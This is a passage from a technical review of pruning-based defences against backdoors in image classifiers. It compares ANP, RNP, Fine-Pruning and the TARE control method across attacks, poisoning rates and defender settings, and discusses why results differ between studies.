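Against Trojan, SIG and AWP, which the table omits, ANP and RNP left an ASR of at most 2.23%. Clean accuracy stayed above 81% in every case, so none of the low rates comes from a ruined classifier. (The paper gives RNP's average clean accuracy as 92.18%, but its rows average 92.40%.)

The averages depend heavily on a few attacks. RNP's 9.2-point lead over ANP comes mostly from feature collision and Adaptive-Blend. Against the other ten attacks, ANP left an average of 7.2% and RNP 5.7%. NAD has a slightly lower average than ANP, but ANP did better against eight of the 12 attacks.

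Li and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, including the tests of rival methods. They wrote their own version of Fine-Pruning, tried different strengths of NAD's distillation term, and adjusted the existing methods to get the best result against each attack. Choosing settings by ASR requires the trigger, so a real defender might not do as well with any of these methods. Authors also know their own method best and have more reason to tune it carefully. Li and colleagues report a single figure for each method and attack, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences such as 0.20% and 0.53% for BadNets mean little.

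### Why ANP fails against feature collision

ANP almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor but left the feature collision attack with an ASR of 74.75%. It also reduced clean accuracy from 94.67% to 81.97%. Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that disturbing the weights cannot single out the backdoor channels when the attacker has optimised the backdoor's features to collide with clean ones.

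RNP reduced the ASR for this attack to 1.80% and kept clean accuracy at 90.93%, while pruning fewer channels than ANP (155 instead of 199). The overlap therefore cannot have been complete. The network had a set of channels that the backdoor depended on and the ordinary task could mostly do without, but ANP ranked the channels badly.

The attack's source class may also explain this. Li and colleagues list class 1 as the source for feature collision and give no source class for the other attacks. ANP relies on a backdoor that pushes images of every other class towards the target. If the feature-collision backdoor works mainly on class 1, activating it would raise the loss on only about 10% of clean images instead of 90%, and other disturbances might raise the loss more. However, after unlearning, the damaged network still predicted class 0 most often, as it did for the other attacks, which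 counts against this explanation.

ANP's failure seems to be real. Li, Jiang and Yi trained their own ResNet-18 with a feature collision backdoor and measured an attack success rate of 77.42% after ANP and 1.55% after RNP. CLP also failed, leaving the rate at 65.87%.

### How well the results hold up in other tests

RNP did worse than ANP against the Dynamic attack, with an ASR of 15.24% compared with 9.20%. Li and colleagues don't explain this result. RNP had lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points, less than the roughly two points they allowed, so it might have done better by pruning more. On German traffic signs, RNP did slightly better than ANP against the same attack, with an ASR of 6.11% compared with 7.27%.

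Three groups used 500 clean images to test ANP, RNP or both on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares the ASRs that Wu and Wang measured in 2021, Li and colleagues in 2023, and Li, Jiang and Yi in 2024.

| Attack | ANP, 2021 | ANP, 2023 | ANP, 2024 | RNP, 2023 | RNP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.45% | 0.53% | 1.12% | 0.20% | 0.54% |
| Blend | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.90% | 0.33% | 1.33% |
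| Clean-label | 3.98% | 15.20% | 5.47% | 8.87% | 0.75% |
| SIG | 0.28% | 1.19% | 5.39% | 0.43% | 0.89% |
| Dynamic | 0.88% | 9.20% | 1.52% | 15.24% | 2.34% |
| WaNet | – | 13.14% | 8.89% | 10.98% | 4.02% |
| Feature collision | – | 74.75% | 77.42% | 1.80% | 1.55% |
| DFST | – | 10.80% | 19.80% | 4.61% | 25.67% |
| LIRA | – | 20.25% | 21.25% | 13.51% | 18.62% |

The groups agree closely on BadNets, Blend and feature collision but disagree on DFST, where RNP outperformed ANP in 2023 and did worse in 2024. Yang and colleagues, who proposed LMR, also found that RNP failed against DFST, so the RNP paper's low figure looks like the exception. For the Dynamic attack, RNP's disadvantage shrinks from six points to less than one.

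The same attack can evidently produce backdoors that are easy or hard to remove, depending on the learning rate, the initial weights and other training settings. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) demonstrates this for Fine-Pruning and the sunglasses trigger on a face recogniser. Fine-Pruning removed the original backdoor but failed on a network trained with the same attack and different settings, because the backdoor channels then also responded to clean images.

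Results for Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 vary even more than those for ANP and RNP. Against SIG, Wu and Wang measured an ASR of 0.32% after Fine-Pruning, Li and colleagues 19.16%, and Li, Jiang and Yi 23.56%. Against WaNet, Li and colleagues measured 68.92%, while Huang and Bu measured 0.62% on a PreActResNet-18, using ten times as many clean images as Li and colleagues. Huang and Bu also found that BadNets still had an ASR of 73.36% after ANP. They link this to the limited data and the small number of training passes. Limited data cannot fully explain the result, since the other groups used fewer images and measured about 1% or less.

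### Changing one property of an attack

BadNets and WaNet differ in several ways, including the trigger's shape, its size and the attacker's control of training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one difference. Li and colleagues also varied one property at a time, which gives clearer evidence of what makes a backdoor hard to prune.

One of these properties was the size of the BadNets trigger. When it grew from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 pixels, about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image, the ASR rose from 0.53% to 9.08% after ANP and from 0.20% to 1.76% after RNP. The backdoor was therefore harder to remove when the trigger was larger, especially for ANP. But size does not explain the differences between attacks, because Blend's trigger covers the whole image and both methods reduced its ASR to 0.5% or less.

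They also changed the number of target classes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the next class, so an image from class 3 is classified as class 4. The table compares attack success rates (ASRs) after repair for this attack and the usual single-target attack.

| Attack | ANP, one target | ANP, all-to-all | RNP, one target | RNP, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
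| BadNets | 0.53% | 6.16% | 0.20% | 1.24% |
| Trojan | 1.00% | 18.84% | 2.23% | 8.78% |
| Blend | 0.50% | 13.81% | 0.33% | 11.56% |

All three attacks became harder to remove with either method. This makes sense for ANP, which relies on a disturbed network drifting towards the target class, because an all-to-all backdoor has no single target class. But Wu and Wang had used ANP to reduce the success rate of an all-to-all Input-aware attack to 0.86%, so the method can work without a common target.

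RNP also succeeded against all-to-all BadNets, although this backdoor has no single target class for the damaged network to favour.

### The ImageNet subset

In this test, each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.53% / 100% | 83.23% / 91.70% | 85.21% / 10.25% | 85.83% / 5.80% |
| Trojan | 89.79% / 100% | 81.40% / 93.69% | 87.41% / 7.48% | 89.30% / 0.59% |
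| Blend | 89.44% / 99.90% | 82.13% / 92.14% | 86.40% / 6.21% | 86.89% / 5.54% |
| SIG | 88.18% / 73.78% | 81.27% / 87.82% | 52.52% / 25.53% | 84.15% / 15.20% |
| Feature collision | 88.95% / 95.77% | 79.36% / 90.52% | 53.01% / 42.69% | 83.36% / 17.23% |
| Average | 88.98% / 93.89% | 81.48% / 91.17% | 72.91% / 18.43% | 85.91% / 8.87% |

NAD and I-BAU left average ASRs of 20.55% and 22.41%. The paper describes the 500-image clean set as 1% of the data, but it is about 4% of this subset's 12,406 training images.

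Fine-Pruning barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR) here, although on CIFAR-10 it had reduced the ASR of BadNets to 15.11%. ANP still worked against BadNets, Trojan and Blend, but for SIG and feature collision it lowered clean accuracy by about 36 points, so its ASRs for these two attacks overstate how well it located the backdoor.

ANP's failure against SIG is the more surprising one, since it had cut the attack's success rate to 1.19% on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy. But ANP had also ruined the network with the SIG backdoor on German traffic signs. Li and colleagues suggest that SIG and feature collision become more effective on high-resolution images. But before repair, both attacks succeeded less often on the ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-10. If "more effective" means only that the backdoor is harder to remove, the suggestion restates the result. The ImageNet test also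 used a deeper network, so resolution may not be the cause.

### When pruning strengthens a backdoor

Fine-Pruning made two of the attacks more successful. For Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 71.86% to 85.22% while clean accuracy fell from 92.16% to 81.82%. For SIG on the ImageNet subset, the ASR rose from 73.78% to 87.82%. These attacks had the lowest ASRs before repair, which left room for an increase. Pruning may strengthen other backdoors too, but the ASR cannot rise if it starts at 100%.

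Li and colleagues do not explain the increases. They may occur because some of the rarely active channels that Fine-Pruning deletes still help the network recognise the true class. For example, suppose the network gives a triggered picture of a dog a score of 5 for "dog" and 4 for the target class, so the attack fails. If the deleted channels contributed 2 to the "dog" score and nothing to the target class, deleting them lowers the "dog" score to 3 and the attack succeeds.

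The pruned network might also have assigned more images to class 0, the target class, whether or not they carried the trigger. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase in attack success on CIFAR-10. The Adaptive-Blend attack failed on 28.14% of triggered images before pruning and only 14.78% afterwards, so at least 47% of the images on which it had failed must have switched to class 0. The pruned network misclassified only 18% of clean images, and some of those errors presumably went to other classes. An evaluator could test for a general shift towards class 0 by counting how often the network assigns untriggered images from other classes to it.

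Wu and Wang saw a related effect with ANP. After only 20 rounds of optimisation, pruning the 4% of channels with the lowest mask values reduced the BadNets ASR to 6.28%. Further pruning lowered the ASR at first, but it rose again once they had pruned more than 10% of channels. They attribute this increase, which disappeared with 100 or more rounds, to a mask that had not yet separated the backdoor channels from the others. Pruning more channels is therefore not always safer, and a defender without the trigger would not notice the ASR rising.

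Backdoors can also survive pruning better when the attacker anticipates it. In two such tests by Li and colleagues, the attack success rate was 24.81% and 54.01% after ANP, and 13.22% and 18.09% after RNP.

### Whether some backdoors use more channels

A backdoor that depends on many channels might be harder to prune than one that depends on a few. Li and colleagues counted the channels that ANP and RNP removed from each CIFAR-10 network. The table lists these counts with the ASR after RNP and the ASR that Li, Jiang and Yi measured after pruning exactly 30 channels with their magnitude-based method.

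| Attack | Pruned by ANP | Pruned by RNP | ASR after RNP | ASR after magnitude-based pruning of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 42 | 28 | 0.33% | 0.87% |
| AWP | 56 | 40 | 1.04% | – |
| BadNets | 94 | 41 | 0.20% | 0.47% |
| Trojan | 96 | 48 | 2.23% | 0.92% |
| Dynamic | 69 | 59 | 15.24% | 0.48% |
| SIG | 88 | 73 | 0.43% | 1.32% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 96 | 78 | 1.09% | – |
| DFST | 165 | 83 | 4.61% | 20.40% |
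| WaNet | 126 | 92 | 10.98% | 3.64% |
| Clean-label | 135 | 103 | 8.87% | 0.62% |
| LIRA | 158 | 112 | 13.51% | 9.72% |
| Feature collision | 199 | 155 | 1.80% | 1.87% |

RNP's largest count is only 3.2% of the 4,810 channels in a ResNet-18. Li and colleagues conclude that few channels carry a backdoor, and that complex attacks such as clean-label, WaNet, feature collision and LIRA create more of these channels. The two methods rank the attacks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 (calculated from the table; 1 would be perfect agreement). This gives the conclusion some support, since the methods search for backdoor channels in different ways.

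The counts show how many channels each method deleted before stopping, which can differ from how many the backdoor needs. A method that ranks channels badly will delete many harmless ones before it reaches the ones the backdoor uses. The counts also correspond to different losses of clean accuracy, since RNP's loss ranged from nothing for SIG to 3.74 points for feature collision.

Li, Jiang and Yi's results make this a serious objection. Their method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of feature collision to 1.87% by deleting 30 channels, while RNP deleted five times as many for nearly the same ASR. Against the clean-label attack, deleting 30 channels worked better than RNP's deletion of 103. They trained their own networks, so these are not the same backdoors, but the results show that neither attack has to occupy a hundred channels. DFST and LIRA might occupy that many, since deleting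 30 channels left more of those backdoors in place. But the backdoor filters in these two attacks can also have small weights, which makes them hard for a magnitude-based method to find.

The counts also vary greatly for the same attack. ANP pruned 42 channels for Blend in the 2023 test and 233 in Wu and Wang's original test, although the ASR afterwards was about 0.5% in both. This difference is larger than the range across the 12 attacks. For SIG, ANP pruned 88 channels in the 2023 test at a poisoning rate of 8%. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues reported 328 at 5% and 466 at 10%, and found that ANP generally prunes more channels when the poisoning rate is higher.

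It is therefore unclear whether complex attacks spread over more channels. Experimenters who have the trigger could test this directly by looking for the smallest set of channels whose removal stops each backdoor at a fixed loss of clean accuracy. They would have to test channels in combination, not one at a time.

### Fewer poisoned images

Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. It corrects the rate in the last row, which the paper misprints as 0.05%. (Li, Jiang and Yi's table has the same error.)

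| Poisoning rate | No repair | ANP | RNP | RNP, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (5,000 images) | 93.40% / 100% | 91.61% / 0.53% | 92.22% / 0.20% | 92.64% / 3.78% |
| 5% (2,500 images) | 92.59% / 100% | 78.83% / 1.63% | 90.26% / 0.32% | 90.18% / 2.51% |
| 1% (500 images) | 92.67% / 99.96% | 59.42% / 75.80% | 84.80% / 5.29% | 86.59% / 4.45% |
| 0.5% (250 images) | 92.36% / 99.18% | 14.42% / 0% | 56.32% / 0% | 77.29% / 0.46% |

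The attack remained almost perfectly effective with a twentieth of the poisoned images, but both pruning methods performed much worse. ANP ruined the network at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. At 1%, it reduced clean accuracy by 33 points and still left an ASR of 75.80%, so it must have deleted many channels that the ordinary task needed before deleting enough of those that carried the backdoor.

RNP held up better, but at 0.5% it lost 36 points of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues evidently did not apply their usual limit of about two points in this test. That limit would have kept clean accuracies higher, but probably would have raised some of the ASRs too. Fine-tuning recovered some of the accuracy at the two lowest rates, but at 10% it raised RNP's ASR from 0.20% to 3.78%.

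Li and colleagues conjecture that a low poisoning rate hides the backdoor channels among the clean ones. The poor trade-off between accuracy and ASR is consistent with this, but they did not measure how much the two sets of channels overlap. A low rate could instead make the backdoor channels respond less distinctively to ANP's disturbance or RNP's unlearning, even if the ordinary task does not use those channels.

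Magnitude-based pruning showed a milder version of the same trend. In Li, Jiang and Yi's tests with BadNets, the ASR after pruning was 0.39% and clean accuracy was 92.15% at a rate of 5%, compared with 3.26% and 88.29% at 1%. For an all-to-all version of the attack with 250 poisoned images, pruning reduced the ASR only from 63.51% to 44.38%.

Huang and Bu found that the poisoning rate had almost no effect on the results of FMP, which prunes and then fine-tunes. At rates from 0.1% to 10%, the ASR for BadNets after FMP stayed below 2%. For Blend, it was 8.53% at the lowest rate and 6.44% at the highest. They do not report ASRs before repair at the lower rates, so it is unclear how strong a backdoor the 50 poisoned images at the 0.1% rate produced. FMP's use of 5,000 clean images for fine-tuning may not fully explain the low ASRs either, because Min and colleagues had found that fine-tuning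 alone left the BadNets ASR at 99.83% at a 1% poisoning rate.

ANP's collapse at low poisoning rates also conflicts with BackdoorBench, where Wu and colleagues found that ANP performed well against all but a few attacks at all five rates they tested. The threshold may explain part of the difference. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that Wu and colleagues chose ANP's threshold using the ASR on test images, which a defender cannot do. They also ran ANP on networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. ANP lowered these networks' clean accuracy by an average of 2.49 points with BackdoorBench's threshold and 6.44 points with a rule that did not use the ASR.

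## Controlled tests of the defender's settings

A pruning method ranks channels, but the defender still has to choose how many to prune, how many clean images to use, which layers to include and whether to fine-tune afterwards. Researchers can measure the effect of each choice by repairing the same network several times and changing one setting at a time.

### How many channels to prune

Li and colleagues varied RNP's threshold on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. A higher threshold removes more channels.

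| Threshold | Channels pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 93.40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 93.39% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 92.84% | 95.50% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.80% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 92.22% | 0.20% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 91.17% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 86.92% | 0% |

As the number of pruned channels rose from 23 to 41, the ASR fell by about 81 points. At a threshold of 0.65, RNP would appear to fail against BadNets, while at 0.8 it would appear to work but reduce accuracy by 6.5 points. Li and colleagues write that thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 consistently gave the best results, but in this sweep 0.7 was the only tested value in that range that removed the backdoor.

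The sudden drop could mean that several channels can each activate the backdoor, so it survives until nearly all of them are pruned. It could also mean that one or two essential channels happen to rank between 24th and 41st. The results of the sweep are consistent with both explanations.

Clean accuracy gives the defender little warning of the drop, since it fell by only 0.58 points over the same range, or about three images in a clean set of 500. RNP has already used those images to learn the mask, so accuracy on them may be higher than on new images.

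### Rules for when to stop

The defender can prune every channel below a fixed threshold, prune a fixed fraction of the channels, or keep pruning until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. She can apply all three rules without triggered images, but a good threshold or fraction usually comes from experiments in which researchers had the trigger. To set an accuracy limit, she only has to decide how much clean accuracy she is willing to lose, and she can measure that loss on her own network.

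Li and colleagues prefer pruning channels below a threshold to pruning a fixed fraction of them. Pruning 1% of the channels, or 48, gave an ASR of 0.47% and a clean accuracy of 91.82%, slightly worse than pruning the 41 channels with mask values below 0.7. This is weak evidence for using a threshold, because every threshold corresponds to some fraction for a single network and mask. The two rules differ only when the defender reuses the same number on another network or attack.

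Wu and Wang made that comparison with ANP on four architectures. They had to prune 5% of a ResNet-18's channels to get a low ASR, but pruning more than 5% of a MobileNet-V2's channels greatly reduced its accuracy. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on all four networks, although they had to halve the disturbance budget for MobileNet-V2. But a threshold does not carry over between methods. ANP's usual 0.2 would prune nothing from the RNP mask in the table above.

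Wu and Wang also suggest that a defender without the attacker's trigger can choose settings by planting a known backdoor in her own network, tuning the method on it, and using the same settings on the suspicious network. They tested this with ANP's trade-off coefficient $\alpha$. Against BadNets, the ASR stayed below 4% for values up to 0.6, and clean accuracy was at least 90% for values of 0.1 or more. Blend and the clean-label attack showed similar trends, so a value tuned on BadNets would have worked for them too. They did not try this with feature collision, which later defeated ANP at its usual settings.

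An accuracy limit can stop the pruning too early. In the RNP sweep, a limit of one point would have ruled out every threshold that removed the backdoor, while a limit of two points would have allowed a threshold of 0.7. Xu and colleagues found that even two points was too strict for ANP. They trained 14 ResNet-18 networks with BadNets backdoors and gave the defender 2,500 clean images. The defender pruned as many channels as possible while keeping the drop in accuracy on those images within two points. The average ASR was still 51%, and only three of the 14 networks ended at or below 5%, the level Xu and colleagues count as removal. On six more networks, trained with a lower learning rate, the defender pruned nothing under the same rule.

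They also set ANP to prune 20% of the channels in eight networks. This removed the backdoor from five of them, with an average loss of 7.67 points, and destroyed two. A fixed fraction can therefore be too large for some networks even when the attack and architecture stay the same.

Xu and colleagues seem to treat this 20% prune as equivalent to ANP's usual threshold of 0.2, but the two rules differ. Twenty per cent of a ResNet-18's 4,810 channels is 962, about four times the 233 that Wu and Wang pruned against Blend at that threshold. The two destroyed networks are therefore little evidence of how the usual threshold performs.

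Wu and Wang's own results are more consistent with the failure of the two-point limit. With 500 clean images, they reduced the BadNets ASR to 0.45% but lost 3.53 points of accuracy, so a two-point limit might have stopped that repair too early as well.

BackdoorBench avoids this problem by using the ASR, which a defender cannot measure, to choose among the thresholds that keep the relative loss of accuracy within 10%. When Xu and colleagues used a rule without the ASR, ANP's average loss of accuracy rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points on networks trained with the WaNet settings but without a working backdoor. They had predicted that the two rules would give results within a point of each other.

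### How many clean images

Wu and Wang repaired ResNet-18 networks with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images. The table gives average clean accuracy followed by average ASR over six attacks, calculated from their results. Before repair, clean accuracy averaged 94.0% and ASR averaged 97.6%.

| Clean images | ANP | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93.5% / 1.9% | 87.1% / 2.1% | 86.7% / 2.2% |
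| 500 | 92.5% / 1.2% | 90.5% / 12.4% | 92.0% / 21.3% |
| 50 | 87.5% / 2.1% | 88.9% / 43.6% | 90.4% / 34.2% |

With 50 images, ANP still stopped most attacks but lowered accuracy by 6.5 points instead of 1.5. Wu and Wang's table gives an average ASR of 5.70% for Blend, with a standard deviation of 8.87 over five runs, so at least one run must have had an ASR above 13%. This contradicts their statement that ANP's ASR was always below 5% with 50 images.

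In Chai and Chen's tests with only ten images, ANP left an average ASR of 36.5%, compared with 9.8% for AWM. This suggests that ANP stops working reliably somewhere between 50 and ten images, although Chai and Chen's networks also started with lower accuracy than Wu and Wang's.

Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning both gave lower accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500. Wu and Wang suspect that a network quickly overfits 500 images and then changes little, which preserves its original accuracy. Such small changes would also preserve more of the backdoor.

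The same problem was more extreme with RNP. Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks, using 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 clean images. For most attacks, the ASR fell as the clean set grew, but so did clean accuracy. Against the clean-label and Dynamic attacks, clean accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to below 30% when the set reached 5,000 images, or 10% of the training data.

Li and colleagues conjecture that these two triggers cover the whole image and resemble clean features, so RNP accidentally prunes more clean channels. That description does not fit the triggers well, because the clean-label attack adds a fixed patch, with adversarial noise only in the training images, and the Dynamic attack draws a patch-like pattern.

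The number of training steps may be a better explanation. Li and colleagues use batches of 128 images, so one pass takes four steps with 500 images and 40 steps with 5,000. If RNP checks accuracy only after each pass, unlearning could continue long after the network is only guessing. Li and colleagues found separately that increasing unlearning from ten to 15 passes did not lower the ASR further but greatly reduced clean accuracy for four of five attacks. They could test this explanation by adding images while keeping the number of steps fixed.

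Xu and colleagues measured how the clean set affects accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. They applied two repairs to ten ResNet-18 networks that they had trained without poisoned images. One repair pruned 30% of the channels in most layers and then fine-tuned the network, and the other only fine-tuned it. They also applied both repairs to backdoored versions of the networks. A few runs did not finish, so some cells include only nine networks.

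| Share of training data in the clean set | Accuracy lost without a backdoor: pruning and fine-tuning | Accuracy lost without a backdoor: fine-tuning only | Backdoors removed: pruning and fine-tuning | Backdoors removed: fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 0.28 points | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 points | 0.97 points | 9 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 points | 1.06 points | 9 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
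| 20% | 1.21 points | 0.72 points | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 points | −0.08 points | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |

The accuracy loss from fine-tuning rises and then falls as the defender's dataset grows. Xu and colleagues explain that with a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger set first means more training steps and only later becomes similar enough to the original data to protect accuracy. For pruning followed by fine-tuning, moving from 1% to 10% of the data reduces the accuracy loss by about two points. Two papers could therefore report quite different accuracy losses for the same method because they gave the defender different amounts of data.

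### Which layers to prune

By default, RNP learns a mask over the whole network. Li and colleagues also restricted the mask to one of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 at a time, again with BadNets. The second column gives the number of channels per layer in each block of a standard ResNet-18.

| Block with the mask | Channels per layer | Channels pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
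| First | 64 | 56 | 73.37% | 9.98% |
| Second | 128 | 67 | 88.60% | 9.40% |
| Third | 256 | 62 | 93.10% | 9.01% |
| Fourth | 512 | 55 | 93.61% | 6.50% |
| All | 64 to 512 | 41 | 92.22% | 0.20% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the backdoor's signal builds up from the early layers to the late ones, so late layers are the better place to prune. They recommend pruning the fourth block if the defender cares most about accuracy, and the whole network if the defender cares most about security.

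The test does not separate the effect of a block's depth from that of its width. The number of pruned channels was similar in each block, but the layers in the first block are an eighth as wide as those in the fourth. Pruning 56 channels from the first block therefore removes a much larger share of it, which could explain the loss of accuracy regardless of where the backdoor is. Only the ASR suggests that the fourth block might be a better target, and it varies much less than accuracy does.

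The gain from using all the blocks is clearer, since that mask removed the fewest channels and gave by far the lowest ASR. Wu and Wang got a similar result with ANP on their small network for handwritten digits. When they applied ANP to every layer, pruning eight neurons left an ASR of 0.32% and a clean accuracy of 99.22%, both slightly better than when they pruned only the convolutional layers.

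Which layers are best to prune can also depend on how the attacker trained the network. Xu and colleagues first used Fine-Pruning on the last convolutional layer of networks that they had trained for 40 passes at a learning rate of 0.1. It failed in all 88 runs, which pruned between 10% and 95% of the layer. They then trained three networks with the same architecture and trigger, but used BackdoorBench's recipe of 100 passes at a rate of 0.01. On these, pruning 30% of the last layer reduced the average ASR to 2.0% and lowered accuracy by 1.49 points. Pruning 30% of the channels across the layers reduced the average ASR to 1.6% but lowered accuracy by 7.11 points.

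### Fine-tuning after pruning

Experiments by Xu and colleagues also show how much pruning adds to fine-tuning. On their 14 networks with BadNets backdoors, ten passes of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 removed none of the backdoors and left an average ASR of 85.6%. Pruning 30% of the channels before the same fine-tuning removed all 14 backdoors and left an average ASR of 1.6%. Pruning 20% before fine-tuning removed ten.

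Fine-tuning without pruning could also remove all 14 backdoors if the learning rate was 0.05. But in a set of eight networks, this lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4.28 points, compared with 2.08 points for pruning 30% and then fine-tuning at the lower rate. Pruning first evidently lets the defender fine-tune at a lower learning rate. Xu and colleagues kept the pruned channels at zero throughout, so fine-tuning could not restore them.

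Fine-tuning helps most when pruning has damaged the network. When Li and colleagues tested RNP at different poisoning rates, fine-tuning restored 21 points of clean accuracy at a rate of 0.5%. At 10%, it restored only 0.42 points and brought back part of the backdoor. A defender who loses only about a point of accuracy to pruning may do better to skip fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning restores more accuracy when the defender has more clean data. Xu and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 that had no backdoor and then fine-tuned it on different amounts of data. With 60% of the network pruned, the remaining accuracy loss was 27.83 points after fine-tuning on 1% of the training data, 12.33 points with 5% and 1.10 points with all of it. With 20% pruned, the loss was 2.83 points with 1% of the data and 0.30 points with all of it. A defender who prunes heavily and has only 500 images cannot rely on fine-tuning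 to recover the lost accuracy.

### Comparing with a network that was never poisoned

Papers usually report the cost of a repair as the drop in clean accuracy on a backdoored network. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the same repair might also damage a clean network. TARE, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, measures that part with a control. ("Tare" is the weight of a container, which a scale subtracts to get the weight of its contents.)

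For each backdoored network, the experimenter trains a twin with the same architecture, training settings and random seed but without the poisoned images. She then applies the same repair $D$ to both. With $Q$ for clean accuracy, the tare is the accuracy that the twin loses:

$$\text{tare}=Q(\theta_{\text{twin}})-Q(D\theta_{\text{twin}})$$

$$\text{difference}=\big[Q(\theta_{\text{pois}})-Q(D\theta_{\text{pois}})\big]-\text{tare}$$

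The second quantity is how much more the repair degrades the network when it has a backdoor. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues usually gave each twin ten poisoned images and used it only if its ASR was below 5%. For Blend, ten images raised the ASR to between 11% and 16%, so they used one image.

They also required a minimum accuracy for a removal to count as successful. In their BackdoorBench tests, this ruled out 48 networks that had a low ASR only because RNP had destroyed them.

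The table gives average losses for BadNets on a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 11 seeds. The poisoned column covers only the runs in which the repair removed the backdoor. A negative number is a gain.

| Method | Loss on the poisoned network | Loss on the twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
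| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |

Every method lowered the accuracy of networks that had no backdoor. For ANP, this loss accounts for 2.49 of the 6.50 points. The 2.49 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 4.60, and it depends on how BackdoorBench chooses the threshold, which is by attack success rate (ASR).

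SAU, I-BAU and Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy more in the twins than in the poisoned networks, partly because the poisoned networks started 2.06 points lower and had less accuracy to lose. After SAU, for example, the two groups' accuracies were within 0.76 points of each other.

The difference is therefore not simply the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. To isolate the effect of a lower starting accuracy, Xu and colleagues made clean networks worse in two ways. When they mislabelled 3% of the training images, these networks lost 0.65 points less accuracy during repair than the twins did. When they instead withheld a quarter of the training data, the starting accuracy was about the same, but the networks lost 0.25 points more than the twins, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Since the effect depends on why the network started lower, they report the tare beside the usual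 accuracy loss and do not subtract it to get a "true" loss from removal.

TARE also found a problem in how BackdoorBench trains some of its networks. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which improves accuracy. For WaNet, BPP and Input-aware, BackdoorBench schedules the first learning-rate reduction at pass 100, but training ends after 100 passes, so the rate is never reduced. Fine-tuning then finishes the training and appears to repair the network while improving its accuracy.

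To test this, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules for WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the twins' losses, averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD.

| Training settings | Learning rate falls | Twin's accuracy before repair | Average loss after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | No (as supplied) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Yes | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets | Yes (as supplied) | 93.71% | 0.50 |
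| BadNets | No | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign of the average loss changed with the schedule in all 44 pairs of seed and setting. The WaNet twins still lost 1.78 points under the original schedule with ANP, which does not retrain the weights. Pruning can therefore look worse than fine-tuning on these attacks partly because fine-tuning benefits from the unfinished training.

This affects at least one repair method described earlier, in which Lin and colleagues zero individual weights in suspicious channels. They reported higher average accuracy after repair than before. When Xu and colleagues ran Lin and colleagues' code on WaNet twins, the repair raised accuracy by 1.11 points under the original schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points when the learning rate fell normally.

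Most of the evidence for TARE comes from BackdoorBench. Xu and colleagues reproduced the schedule effect in one other toolkit, and all their own image tests used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with ResNet or VGG networks. A low starting accuracy also has a limited effect, because every method tested against a given attack starts from the same poisoned network. Ranking methods by accuracy lost therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy after repair. The starting accuracy can still mislead readers who look at one method's drop in accuracy on its own or compare drops across attacks.

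A defender cannot build an exact twin because she does not know which training images carry the trigger, but a clean network trained independently with the same recipe can replace it. This substitute gave average errors of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU. The errors ranged from 1.58 to 6.79 points for the less stable methods, including ANP, so an experimenter would need to average over several networks.

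## Controlled tests across network architectures

A defender can choose how many channels to prune, but usually not the network's architecture. Li and colleagues compared ANP and RNP on four architectures, using the same three attacks and the same number of clean images. Both methods stopped the backdoors on all four architectures, but they also greatly reduced clean accuracy on EfficientNet-B0.

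### Structure of the four networks

VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman designed in 2014, is a plain stack of layers. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers, each with 3 × 3 filters and 64 to 512 channels. Every filter takes all the channels of the previous layer as input, so deleting a channel removes only one of at least 64 inputs.

ResNet-18 uses similar filters and widths. He et al. added skip connections, which carry a block's input $x$ around two layers $F$ and add it to their output, $y=x+F(x)$. If the defender deletes one of the output channels of $F$, the corresponding channel of $y$ still carries the signal from $x$.

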